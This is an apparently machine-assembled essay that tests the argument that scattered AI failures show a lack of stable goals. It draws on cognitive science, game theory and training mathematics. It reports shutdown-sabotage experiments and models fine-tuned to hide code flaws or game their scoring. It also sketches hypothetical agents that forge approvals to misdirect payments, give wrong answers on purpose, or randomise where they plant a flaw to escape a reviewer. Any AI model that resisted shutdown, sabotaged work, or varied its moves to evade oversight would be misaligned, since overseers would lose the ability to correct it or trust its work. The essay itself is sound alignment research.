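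By contrast, a person can act purposefully and still show high variance when measured against a single target. Suppose someone spends free Saturdays gardening, writing a local history or practicing the violin, depending on mood. An observer who treated violin practice as the target would find a lot of variance. Yet on any given Saturday, one purpose explains nearly everything the person does, and someone who is good at all three activities may get a great deal done.

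The commenter who distinguished relative from absolute coherence thought that people's projects need not serve any grand project, and that people can take up new ones without fitting them to the old. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, another LessWrong post, makes the stronger claim that no human or other animal has the coherence of a utility maximizer, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce it. If this is right, a system can have several real goals without having an overarching one.

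Whether someone has a coherent goal, in the argument's sense, therefore depends on which occasions are compared. The gardener has one across the hours of a Saturday but may not have one across the year. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures will not correspond to the pursuit of "any stable goal". They compare separate runs of the same task, so their evidence concerns goals that last from one run to the next.

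### A new goal in every run

David Johnston, who defended much of the paper in the discussion under RobertM's post, considered a system that picks an objective at random and then pursues it. To see how it would score, suppose an agent handles a company's payments and can send the money to any of four accounts, but the company wants it sent to account C. At the start of each run, the agent picks one of the four at random, then spends hundreds of steps getting the money there, forging approvals when necessary.

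In ten runs, the agent might draw C five times, A twice, B twice and D once. These counts match the earlier example of one question asked ten times, so error-incoherence is 0.66 by squared distance and close to 1 by the Kullback–Leibler version for single answers. The failures are variance-dominated, but in each run a single goal explains what the agent did.

If the agent never draws C and chooses evenly among the other three accounts, it misdirects the money every time. Its error-incoherence is then about 0.33 by squared distance and 0.63 by the Kullback–Leibler version. Because one value is below one half and the other is above it, the choice of formula determines whether this agent's failures count as mostly variance.

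Johnston doubted that such a system would be stable. If it loses enough information about its past to need a new goal today, it will probably lose that goal tomorrow, and it will end up flailing despite its abilities. This worry is reasonable for a system that must remember its goals from one day to the next, but it is weaker for a language-model agent in the middle of a run, because the agent's transcript records its earlier steps. Once the agent has written down a plan to pay account B, it generates every later step from text that includes that plan. A chance event near the beginning could then fix the goal for the rest of the run.

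The main reply to the example is that goals which differ between copies of a system cannot form a single plan. Sohl-Dickstein made a similar point in reply to RobertM, saying that an untrained goal would probably vary between runs and over time. The claim about runs follows fairly naturally if the scatter comes from differing goals. The claim about time needs separate evidence, because the finding Sohl-Dickstein cited, that error-incoherence rises with length, compares the outcomes of different runs. Two agents that chose different accounts at the start will be hard to tell apart after three steps and very far apart after three hundred, even if neither agent's goal ever changes. To show that goals drift, researchers would have to look for changes within a single run.

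The reply is strong if the harm requires many copies to cooperate without a chance to agree on anything, for example if one copy must hide a flaw in a program so that another can exploit it months later. Copies with different goals will not reliably finish each other's work. The reply is much weaker if one run can do serious damage alone, as a long run with access to a company's accounts could. It is also weaker if copies share files or messages, since one copy can then leave instructions that others follow.

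Different goals may also share intermediate steps. Money, access and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any purpose, so copies of a system might all resist being shut down even if their final goals were unrelated. The system would then show bias when tested on shutdown but variance when tested on final goals.

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post presents it as reassuring that incoherence, unlike a hidden and consistent aim, would be "obvious at every stage of development". That holds for a system whose behavior changes on almost every attempt. But a system whose goal varies at random between runs could have the intended goal in most runs and a harmful one in one run out of a thousand. Thirty runs would then have only about a 3% chance of including the harmful goal.

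## Random error from uncertainty and limited computation

The argument's second premise is that a system with a coherent goal would err consistently. The agent that misdirected company payments is not a test of this premise, because it drew a new goal in every run. A better test is an agent whose goal never changes, which can still succeed in some runs and fail in others if it is unsure of the facts and has limited computation.

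### Uncertainty is not enough

Uncertainty alone does not produce variance in a model's answers. Suppose an agent wants to answer a question correctly and must choose between A and B. A is correct, but the agent's evidence makes B look 60% likely. If the agent always picks the option it finds more likely, it answers B in every run, so all of its error is bias. The same would be true if B looked only 51% likely.

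The answers vary only if something else differs between runs. The evidence might differ, as when an agent searches the web and gets different pages. The reasoning in one run might reach a consideration that another run misses. Or the agent might have no direct access to the probabilities it assigns and have to estimate its best guess from a few imagined cases that differ each time.

Random choices during generation are enough to make a language model reason differently from one run to the next. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most likely next piece of text, and Hägele and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely piece, so it would answer an identical prompt the same way every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Its variance on that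 prompt would be close to 0. Changing the temperature doesn't change the trained parameters, so it can hardly give a model a goal or remove one.

A model with a fixed 60–40 belief would show no variance if it stated probabilities instead of picking a letter. The frontier models still showed some when they stated probabilities, so it must have come from runs that reached different beliefs or reported the same belief differently.

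### One belief, different answers

Now suppose the agent cannot directly access its own odds. It can only imagine one possible case at a time, and B is correct in 60% of the cases it imagines. Each imagined case is called a *draw*. If the agent makes one draw per run and gives the answer that is correct in that draw, it says B in 60% of runs and A in 40%.

By the Kullback–Leibler approximation for single-letter answers, error-incoherence is then 0.4 (the runs that depart from the modal answer) divided by 0.6 (the runs that miss the target), or 0.67. If the agent makes three draws and goes with the majority, it answers B whenever at least two of them favor B. The chance of that is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so error-incoherence falls to 0.352/0.648, or 0.54. In general, for an odd number of draws *k*,

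$$q_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,k-j}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence}\approx\frac{1-q_k}{q_k}$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of runs in which the agent gives the answer it finds likelier. The table also shows what happens if the evidence points the other way, so that the agent finds the correct answer 60% likely.

| How the agent answers | Errors when it favors the wrong answer | Error-incoherence | Errors when it favors the right answer | Error-incoherence |
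|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 60% | 0.67 | 40% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.54 | 35% | 1 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.47 | 32% | 1 |
| Always the likelier option | 100% | 0 | 0% | No errors to divide |

The agent's goal is to answer correctly in every row of the table, and its belief changes only between the two halves. In the first half, error-incoherence ranges from 0.67 to 0 depending only on how much the agent thinks. In the second half, it stays at 1 while the error rate falls, which is the effect Graham and colleagues described when the most common answer is correct. The agent in this half considers the right answer more likely, but errs because it stops thinking too soon.

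The scores depend on the formula. With squared distance, the agent that favors the wrong answer scores 0.40 with one draw and 0.32 with five. These scores equal its share of right answers, and both are below one half, so its failures are not variance-dominated by that measure. Even with the Kullback–Leibler formula, a one-draw agent scores above one half on such a question only if its confidence in the wrong answer is below two thirds. At 90% confidence, it scores 0.11.

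A test contains both kinds of question, though. Suppose an agent is 60% confident in one option on each of ten questions, and that option is correct on six of them, so its confidence is well calibrated. With one draw per question, it answers 52% correctly and its error-incoherence over the set is 0.83. With three draws, these become 53% and 0.75, and with five, 54% and 0.68. If it always gives the likelier option, it answers 60% correctly and its error-incoherence is 0. (Measured by squared distance, error-incoherence is 0.50 with one draw and 0.47 with five.) Error-incoherence can therefore fall from 0.83 to 0 while accuracy rises by only eight percentage points and the agent's goal stays the same.

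The same arithmetic applies to an agent with a bad goal. Suppose a saboteur wants to give the wrong answer and rightly thinks that A is 60% likely to be correct. It draws one answer and gives the other. In 60% of runs it draws A and answers B, as it intended, but in the other 40% it draws B and mistakenly gives the right answer, A. It has the same record as the well-meaning agent who favored B, and the same error-incoherence of 0.67.

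One of the paper's authors had told RobertM that a deceptive schemer maps cleanly onto bias. That is right for a schemer that knows the relevant facts and has time to work out what to do. At 90% confidence, the saboteur would give the wrong answer in nine runs out of ten, and most of its error would be bias. So the second premise could hold if restricted to tasks well within a system's abilities. But in the study, variance dominated the errors on the tasks that took the models longest, which are the least likely to be well within their abilities.

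### Why an agent might stop after one draw

Whether an agent serious about its goal should make more than one draw depends on how much time and computation each draw takes. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, worked out how many draws a person should make when each one takes time that could go toward the next decision.

They considered an agent choosing between two options, where the probability it gives the likelier one is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. An agent that guesses is right half the time. By their formula, one draw raises this to 67%, and taking the majority of three draws raises it to 70%. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would be right 75% of the time, so the first draw provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

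Suppose also that acting takes five seconds and each draw takes one. A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. In ten minutes, an agent that makes one draw per decision gets through 100 decisions and expects to finish about 33 points ahead. An agent that makes three draws is right more often, but it gets through only 75 decisions and expects to finish 30 points ahead. Vul and colleagues found that, with this scoring, one draw is best whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a draw. The best number of draws hardly changed when they tried more flexible rules, such as stopping once one option has a large enough lead.

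People often seem to guess this way. Vul and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their answers centered close to the best possible estimate but were spread out much as real baking times are, as if each person had thought of a cake or two. However, the experiment compared different people, who may simply know different cakes. Studies in which one person guesses repeatedly are closer to resampling a model, and Vul and colleagues cite several in which the errors in a person's successive guesses were independent.

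Some evidence conflicts with this account. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) compared a large set of models of people's choices and rejected both the idea that people choose each option in proportion to how likely they think it is to be correct and the idea that they average a few draws. In that task, the variability came mainly from noisy estimates of the background odds and from noise in the decision itself. The second premise doesn't depend much on which account is right, because on either one a person can keep the same goal and answer differently the next time.

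Under the calculation by Vul and colleagues, random error is justified only when more draws would take time or effort. If draws took neither, the agent should make as many as it can, and its answers would stop varying. An agent has more reason to keep thinking before a slow, important action than when answering hundreds of quick questions. Random error is therefore easier to reconcile with a strongly held goal when the stakes are low or time is short.

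### People who were trying to answer correctly

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured how much of people's error is random when their goal is hardly in doubt. Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 cards, about three per second, and had to say which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Each card showed a striped pattern at some angle, and each deck favored a different angle. The best method is to add up how strongly each card supports each deck and choose the deck with the most support.

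People did worse than this method would. Their errors could have come from seeing the cards, weighing and adding the evidence, or choosing a response. These sources leave different patterns in the choices. For example, noise in choosing a response should not depend on the number of cards, but the variability rose almost in proportion to it. When the researchers fitted all three sources together, they attributed 89% of the variability to weighing and adding the evidence in their first experiment and 96% in their second.

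The second experiment also tested how precisely participants could see angles. In half of the trials, participants heard a tone that meant they should ignore the sequence and judge only the last card. In these trials, they could tell angles apart to within about 2.4 degrees. Poor vision could explain their mistakes on whole sequences only if that figure had been about 21 degrees.

Even so, a participant might have been weighing the evidence badly in the same way every time. *Noise in Cognition*, a later review, notes that a deterministic calculation could also explain such inefficiency. So Drugowitsch and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they secretly showed each sequence again later in the session. Someone who consistently weighs the evidence badly should make the same choice both times, while someone whose reasoning is noisy will often switch. None of the twenty participants reported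 noticing the repeats.

The participants often switched answers. Fixed biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, accounted for only 33% of the shortfall with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was random error, nearly all of it from weighing and adding up the evidence from the cards. With two decks, this error wasted about 30% of the information in every card. The researchers doubted that inattention, lack of practice or tiredness was to blame, because their models allowed for occasional random responses and accuracy stayed steady throughout.

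These figures are not directly comparable with a language model's error-incoherence. Drugowitsch and colleagues measured error against the choice an ideal reasoner would make after seeing the same cards, rather than against the deck the cards came from. They therefore did not count it as an error when an unlucky sequence would have misled even an ideal reasoner. But they also divided error into bias and variance, and about two thirds of it was variance. Few people would conclude from this that the participants lacked a stable goal during the task.

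Random error built up as people added more cards, but they departed from the ideal choice less often on long sequences, because every card also brought new evidence. With *n* cards, the evidence grows in proportion to *n*, while the typical size of the noise grows only with the square root of *n*. A model reasoning about a fixed exam question gets no new evidence. If each step of its reasoning adds some noise and little information, its answers could scatter more as it goes on, even though it is trying to do the same thing throughout. Hägele and colleagues similarly suggest in their discussion that variance typically accumulates along a run unless something actively corrects it, but they did not investigate the mechanism.

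In psychology, *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* separates a person's decision strategy from how precisely the person carries it out. A person can follow the right strategy imprecisely or a wrong one precisely, so the paper recommends testing every combination of the two. The second premise relies on inferring a lack of strategy from scattered results, without first separating strategy from precision.

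### When a fixed mistake looks like noise

Some of what looks random may not be random. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that neuroscientists too readily blame noise in the brain for variable behavior, and that in complex tasks a larger cause is the brain's use of a simplified, slightly wrong method.

They give the example of a politician who hires two polling companies. Every week, company A asks 900 people whether they approve of the politician, and company B asks 100. The best estimate gives A's result nine times the weight of B's, but the politician wrongly assumes the samples are the same size and takes a plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the best estimate is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points in a given week, and the plain average by about 2.6.

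Over many weeks, both estimates average out to the true 60%, so all of their error is variance. Yet the politician's extra error comes entirely from one mistaken assumption, applied the same way every week. The politician has a steady goal and method but a wrong *world model*, meaning a wrong view of how things are.

In a second example, Beck and colleagues built two simple detectors to tell whether a striped image tilted left or right. They matched one to the width of the stripes and the other to stripes half as wide. Then they showed both detectors the same image many times, adding a little random speckle each time. The standard deviation of the mismatched detector's response was 54 times that of the matched detector's. The speckle caused all the variation in both responses, but the wrong method magnified a trivial amount of randomness into a large one.

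Drugowitsch and colleagues found that most of the shortfall was random. Their apparent disagreement with Beck and colleagues comes partly from what the experimenter holds fixed. If the politician received the same two poll results again, the plain average would be the same. The mistake would count as bias in an experiment that repeats the inputs, but as variance in one that lets the polls vary. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* makes a related distinction by dividing variable errors into intrinsic noise and oversensitivity to particular observations.

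The language-model experiments have a version of this problem, because the example questions in the prompt were not the same in every run. Suppose a model always favored whichever letter was correct in the last example. Its answers would change with the examples, and the calculation would count those changes as variance even though its habit stayed the same. Comparing the three runs that share a set of examples with runs that use other sets would help show how much of the variance comes from changing the examples. Even the variance within a single set could come from a flawed but fixed way of reasoning that magnifies small differences in wording.

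### What averaging does to a model's errors

If random error in reasoning causes much of the scatter, combining several attempts should remove much of the scatter. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions in GPQA. For each question, they collected 320 answers, all of which gave a probability for every option. They formed ten separate groups of up to 32 answers, averaged the probabilities within each group, and treated each average as a single answer.

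Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and bias did not change. For a group of *E* answers,

$$\text{Error-incoherence}_E=\frac{\text{Variance}/E}{\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}/E}$$

For example, suppose variance makes up 80% of a model's error. Averaging four of its answers reduces that share to 50%, and averaging 32 reduces it to 11%. The more natural interpretation is that averaging cancels noise without changing the model's aims, whatever they are. If high error-incoherence showed that a model had no stable goal, averaging 32 of its answers would seem to give it one.

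But this result cannot show where the noise came from. The variance of an average of independent quantities shrinks at this rate regardless of what makes the quantities differ. It would shrink at the same rate if a model drew a new goal in each run and its stated probabilities varied for that reason.

The team also varied how much the models were allowed to reason. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings, while Sonnet 4's limit ranged from 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) to about 16,000. Raising the setting or limit improved performance, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra draws likewise made the agent with ten questions a little more accurate and lowered its error-incoherence.

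This can be consistent with the finding that longer runs are more variable, because the experimenter sets the budget in advance, whereas the length of a run at a given budget also depends on how the reasoning goes. A person who spends unusually long on an exam question may be checking the answer carefully or may be stuck. If models tend to run long when they are stuck, long runs will be more variable even though larger budgets help overall. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help by giving models more chance to backtrack and correct errors, although the companies have not published how the budgets work. Run length had a much larger effect than the budget, so any correction that larger budgets allowed was weak.

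### Would a capable agent remove its own noise?

The best reply is that an agent with a goal has a reason to fix its random errors. A capable agent could reduce them by reasoning through a problem several times and comparing the results. Developers want to reduce them too, and RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the leading companies are putting considerable effort into systems that solve very hard problems reliably over long periods. On this view, people and today's models may make random errors while trying to do something, but a highly capable system that still made them would probably not be trying very hard.

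This reply is partly right. The calculation by Vul and colleagues implies that noise should shrink as thinking takes less time and computation, so limited computation is a weaker explanation for noise in a system with plenty of both. But Sohl-Dickstein's distinction between the amount of error and its makeup matters here too. If the ten-question agent averages away all its noise, its error rate drops from 48% to 40%, and every remaining error repeats. On the four questions where its evidence misleads it, more thinking makes it wrong more often. The reply therefore raises a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that consistent error looks like a misaligned goal, because a well-meaning agent that had removed its own noise would make only consistent errors.

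An agent also has to notice its noise before it can correct for it, and people seem to be poor at this. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average tilt of a group of striped patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in what they see but don't notice the noise they add when they combine what they have seen. If language models have the same weakness, they will overestimate the reliability of a single line of reasoning and fail to try another.

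The largest obstacle is that an agent cannot always try again. Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the world are often irreversible, which makes averaging impractical once an agent has acted. *From drift to hot mess failures* gives the examples of sent emails, deleted records and leaked secrets. It adds that a run can also become irreversible before anything outside it has changed, when the agent commits early to a wrong plan and then finds reasons for it.

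An agent can think several times before acting even when its actions are irreversible. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each one. It will finish only 13% of the time. If it instead decides each step by a majority of three independent attempts, the chance of a slip falls to about 0.03% per step, and it finishes 94% of the time. That gain is worth tripling the amount of thinking, so an agent that cared about the outcome and knew about its slips would have good reason to do it.

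The calculation assumes that the agent can put each decision to a vote and that the attempts fail independently. Voting works for a choice between A and B, but two good plans for rewriting a program may have no sensible average. Attempts within one run are rarely independent, since they all start from the same record of the agent's earlier steps. If the agent misread the request at the first step, the three attempts at step fifty will probably share the misreading and agree. In another run it may read the request correctly and succeed. The outcomes will then vary from run to run, even though the agent checked every step and was always trying to do what the user asked.

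## Answers that vary through exploration, indifference or ambiguity

An agent that reasons imprecisely would do better without the noise, but an agent's answers can also vary for other reasons. The agent may benefit from being unpredictable, or it may want to find out what happens when it tries something else. It may not care which answer it gives, or its instructions may support more than one. Error-incoherence counts all of this variation as variance whenever some of the answers miss the target.

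### When it pays to be unpredictable

David Johnston argued that a capable system with the wrong objective should err consistently unless randomizing is at least as good as any fixed choice. A commenter replying to him under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought this exception covered many economically valuable and dangerous situations. The commenter pointed out that randomizing is often the best way to play a game. An ideal player would therefore make different moves in different games, and would score as heavily incoherent on the study's measure however well it played.

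Matching pennies is the simplest case. Two players each hide a coin, heads or tails up, and then reveal it. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability *p*. This player's expected score is 2*p* − 1 if the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2*p* if the opponent shows tails. An opponent who has worked out *p* will pick whichever is worse for the first player, who can then expect

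$$\min(2p-1,\;1-2p)=-|2p-1|$$

This is highest, at 0, when *p* is one half. With any other value, an observant opponent wins on average, and a player who always shows heads loses every round to such an opponent. When both players randomize evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a researcher resamples a model as the first player in a round where the opponent's hidden coin shows heads. The target is the winning move, which is also heads. A model that plays perfectly shows heads in half the runs. Its error-incoherence is about 0.95 by the Kullback–Leibler version for single answers, so nearly all of its error is variance. By squared distance it is 0.5. A model that always shows heads makes no errors in this round and makes the same error every time in rounds where the opponent shows tails, so its error-incoherence over many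 rounds is 0. The measure would rate this second model as more coherent, even though it is much easier to beat.

Varied moves in a game do not prove that a model is playing strategically, though. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) distinguishes deciding to randomize from mechanically producing random moves, and argues that earlier work often confused the two. A model could identify randomizing as the right strategy and still fall into a pattern, or it could vary its moves without any strategic reason.

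An agent with a harmful goal can have the same reason to randomize. Suppose a saboteur wants to plant a flaw in one of four files, and a reviewer has time to inspect only one. If the saboteur picks the file at random, it escapes notice three times in four. If it always picked the same file, a reviewer who learned the habit would catch it every time. If researchers later test each file with its own automatic check, each check passes in three quarters of the runs, so the error-incoherence is 0.75 by the formula for SWE-Bench. The failures are variance-dominated even though one fixed goal explains them all.

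The result depends on what the researchers score. If they scored only whether a run contained a flaw, the saboteur would fail every time and all of its error would be bias. So the claim that a deceptive schemer's errors show up clearly as bias holds here only if the researchers already know which outcome the schemer cares about.

Both examples involve someone who might predict the agent's choice. Without such a person, the expected score of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' scores, so it cannot beat the best option. *Why Be Random?* examines whether randomizing is ever more than a convenient shortcut, and traces the most famous arguments for it to three fields, including game theory and experimental design.

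### Trying the less familiar option

An agent may also vary its choices to learn. For example, an agent might have to choose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. If it always plays the machine with the better record so far, it may settle on the worse one after a few unlucky plays and never find out. Thompson sampling avoids this. Before each play, the agent draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from its current beliefs, then plays the machine with the higher draw.

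Suppose the agent starts by treating every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each machine. It then plays A three times, wins twice, and has not yet tried B. Its average estimate of the payout rate is now 60% for A and 50% for B. The estimate for B is so uncertain that the agent would draw a higher rate for B than for A, and so choose B, in 40% of resampled runs. By the time it has played each machine 100 times, with 60 wins on A and 40 on B, it would choose B in only about 0.2% of runs. Its goal is to win money throughout, and its choices vary less because it has learned which machine to play.

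If A is the better machine and the researcher makes A the target, the agent's first free choice has an error-incoherence of 0.6 by squared distance and about 1 by the Kullback–Leibler version. Those errors give the agent information it can use on later plays. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that the best choices in such problems are usually too hard to compute, but that random exploration, done well, can come close to them.

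An agent could explore deliberately rather than randomly by picking the machine it knows less about, and it would then make the same choice in every run. Psychologists call this *directed exploration*. They use the horizon task to separate it from random exploration in people, a task that *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* credits to Wilson and colleagues.

Participants play many short games with two slot machines whose average payouts change from game to game. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a version in which each game lasts 5 or 10 plays and the experimenter dictates the first four, leaving the participant one or six free choices. A participant with six can use the early ones to learn more about the machines, but a participant with only one should pick the machine that looks better,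 because there is no later choice that new information could improve.

In some games, participants must first play one machine once and the other three times. Directed exploration is how much more often they then pick the less familiar machine with six choices left than with one. In other games, they must first play each machine twice, so neither offers more information. Random exploration is how much more often they then pick the machine with the lower average with six choices left than with one. Subtracting the same person's behavior with one choice left removes variability unrelated to exploring.

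People seem to choose more randomly when doing so is more useful, and this random exploration seems to have different causes from directed exploration. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* used magnetic stimulation to link a region at the front of the brain to directed but not random exploration. Yet much of what looks like exploration may be ordinary noise. Neuroscientists who combined learning models with brain imaging and pupil measurements traced most choices of the worse-looking option to imprecise learning from earlier rewards. A single set of scattered choices fits either account, which is why the horizon task varies how much participants can gain from exploring.

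A language model answering an exam question gains nothing by trying a different answer on each run, because no run has access to the results of the others. Exploration is more useful within a long run, where a programming agent can try a fix, run the tests and try something else. Two runs that start with different fixes may end with different results. Exploration is also useful during training, when a model has to produce varied attempts to reveal which ones work.

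### Training that leaves some spread

Some forms of training reward a model for keeping part of this variety. In a common setup, developers start from a reference model and train a new one to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. If *r*(*a*) is the reward for answer *a*, π(*a*) is the new model's probability of giving that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the training objective is

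$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find the best model, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals β ln *Z* minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π\*. The first of these terms does not depend on the new model, and the second is smallest when π is the same as π\*. The best model therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards higher rewards, but it does not drop an answer that the reference model would sometimes give.

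Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, one answer earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and β is 0.5. The model that scores highest on the objective gives the better answer *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as often as the other, so it still gives the worse answer in 12% of runs. It scores about 0.72. A model that always gave the better answer would score about 0.65, because the larger penalty would outweigh the extra reward. With β at 1, the worse answer would appear in 27% of runs, and with β at 0.1, in about 0.005%.

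The reference model matters as much as the reward. If it gives the worse answer 95% of the time, the best model at β = 0.5 still gives that answer in 72% of runs. Measured by squared distance, error-incoherence is 0.28 for this model and 0.88 for the one that started from an even split. Both are optimal for the same objective, and the first model's errors are mostly repeated while the second's are mostly scattered only because they started training from different reference models.

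This is a mathematical model, and real training differs from it. Some developers use a very small penalty or none, and training normally stops well short of the optimum. The temperature at generation also changes the result. If the whole answer were a single piece of text, a temperature of 0.6 would reduce the 12% to about 3%. A model that is optimal for a training objective also may not have that objective as its own goal. But the calculation shows that successful training towards one fixed objective can produce a model that errs at random.

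### No preference between the options

An agent that does not care which of two options it gets loses nothing by choosing differently each time. In the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, two outcomes of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Such an agent might pick Tuesday for a routine backup in one run and Wednesday in the next. If a researcher has labelled only one of those days correct, the agent will seem to fail at random.

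Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices between two outcomes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option had shaped this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on two scales. The first had four points, each favoring one country or the other, and the second added a neutral midpoint. They tried every pair of countries in both orders and repeated the comparisons three times.

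On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, much as in the earlier work. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so they did not repeat the original calculation exactly. But that difference cannot explain the change from a ranking to complete equality.

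The result shows how much forcing a choice can affect the answers, but it does not prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Training could have taught the model to reply neutrally about the value of lives, whatever it would choose if forced to. The forced choices also had a pattern, since purely random ones would not have produced a ranking. Graham and colleagues suggest that a model with no preference might choose based on weak cues, such as associations with a country's name. If those cues favor the same answer in every run, indifference will look like bias.

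A model's answers can also vary with the wording of the question. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions at a temperature of 0 and changed details that should not matter, such as whether the options ran from most to least important or the reverse. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. A researcher who resampled with only one ordering could miss this, because a model that followed the order of the options would give the same answer every time.

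### Instructions with two readings

Ambiguity can affect the results of a test of goals, as a dispute about shutdown shows. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. If the experiment is treated as a test of goals, this behaviour looks like self-preservation.

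In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reported a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking around the file system first was a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times. The last column of the table shows the squared-distance formula applied to their results, with compliance as the target.

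| Version | Runs that complied | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | 0.07 |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% | 0.84 |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% | No errors to divide |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | No errors to divide |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% | No errors to divide |

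The model's trained parameters were the same in every row, but as the instructions became clearer, its errors went from almost entirely repeated to mostly scattered, and then disappeared. The 0.84 therefore doesn't show that the model lacked a goal. The team examined the model's reasoning and found, in every failed run, a statement that it needed to finish the maths or at least save its progress. In 89% of the failures in the second version, they also found speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

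The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs of each. Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions did not remove the resistance completely, and Google DeepMind found Palisade's wording less effective than its own. Google DeepMind accepted that a modified test, or many more runs, might bring resistance back. It also did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and argued only that this test is too sensitive to wording to detect one.

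Some readers thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation. One compared the second version to a maths quiz where the organizer says, "If someone tries to take your pen, let them." Few people would then hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because when the problems are trivially easy and a dramatic warning suddenly appears, a player may reasonably suspect that getting around the warning is the puzzle.

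Another reader argued that the model had correctly noticed that being shut down would stop it from finishing, and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. On this view, clear wording suppresses one instance of a general pattern, and developers cannot write an instruction for every way an AI system might protect its ability to complete a task. Nanda argued that a goal that comes from the prompt, and that another line in the prompt can override, is much less worrying than one a model carries from task to task.

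The two sides disagree about how dangerous the behavior is, but they agree that the model was trying to complete its task in the runs that failed. The case therefore counts against the claim that scattered failures show a system has no stable goal. It is compatible with the weaker claim that a *wrong* goal does not cause such failures, provided that finishing the maths does not count as a wrong goal.

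### Removing ambiguity and indifference

If ambiguity and indifference cause much of the variation in models' answers, models should answer more consistently when questions exclude both. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions intended to do this for their main experiment. Each is short and clear, and has either high stakes or an obviously better answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. The rest cover values, the model's knowledge of itself and its situation, and users who want the model to agree with a delusion.

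The team put each question to each model 20 times and let it answer in its own words. A model that found a question unclear, or had no preference, could say so, and saying so every time counted as a consistent position. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the 20 answers together and sorted them into groups. Two answers belonged in different groups if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. The score is the entropy of the groups,

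$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible, 0.69 nats if they split evenly into two camps, and about 3 nats if all 20 contradict one another. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones.)

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get that score if one of its 20 answers contradicted the rest on about 30% of the questions and its answers to the other questions were fully consistent. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

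Narrowly fine-tuned models were much less consistent. Narrow fine-tuning is extra training on examples of one specific kind of behavior, and researchers use it to build deliberately misaligned models for study. One such model had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and another to exploit the way its work was scored. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When the team asked it to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. All the fine-tuned models started from GPT-4.1, which took a single position on that question, so the extra training must have introduced the contradictions.

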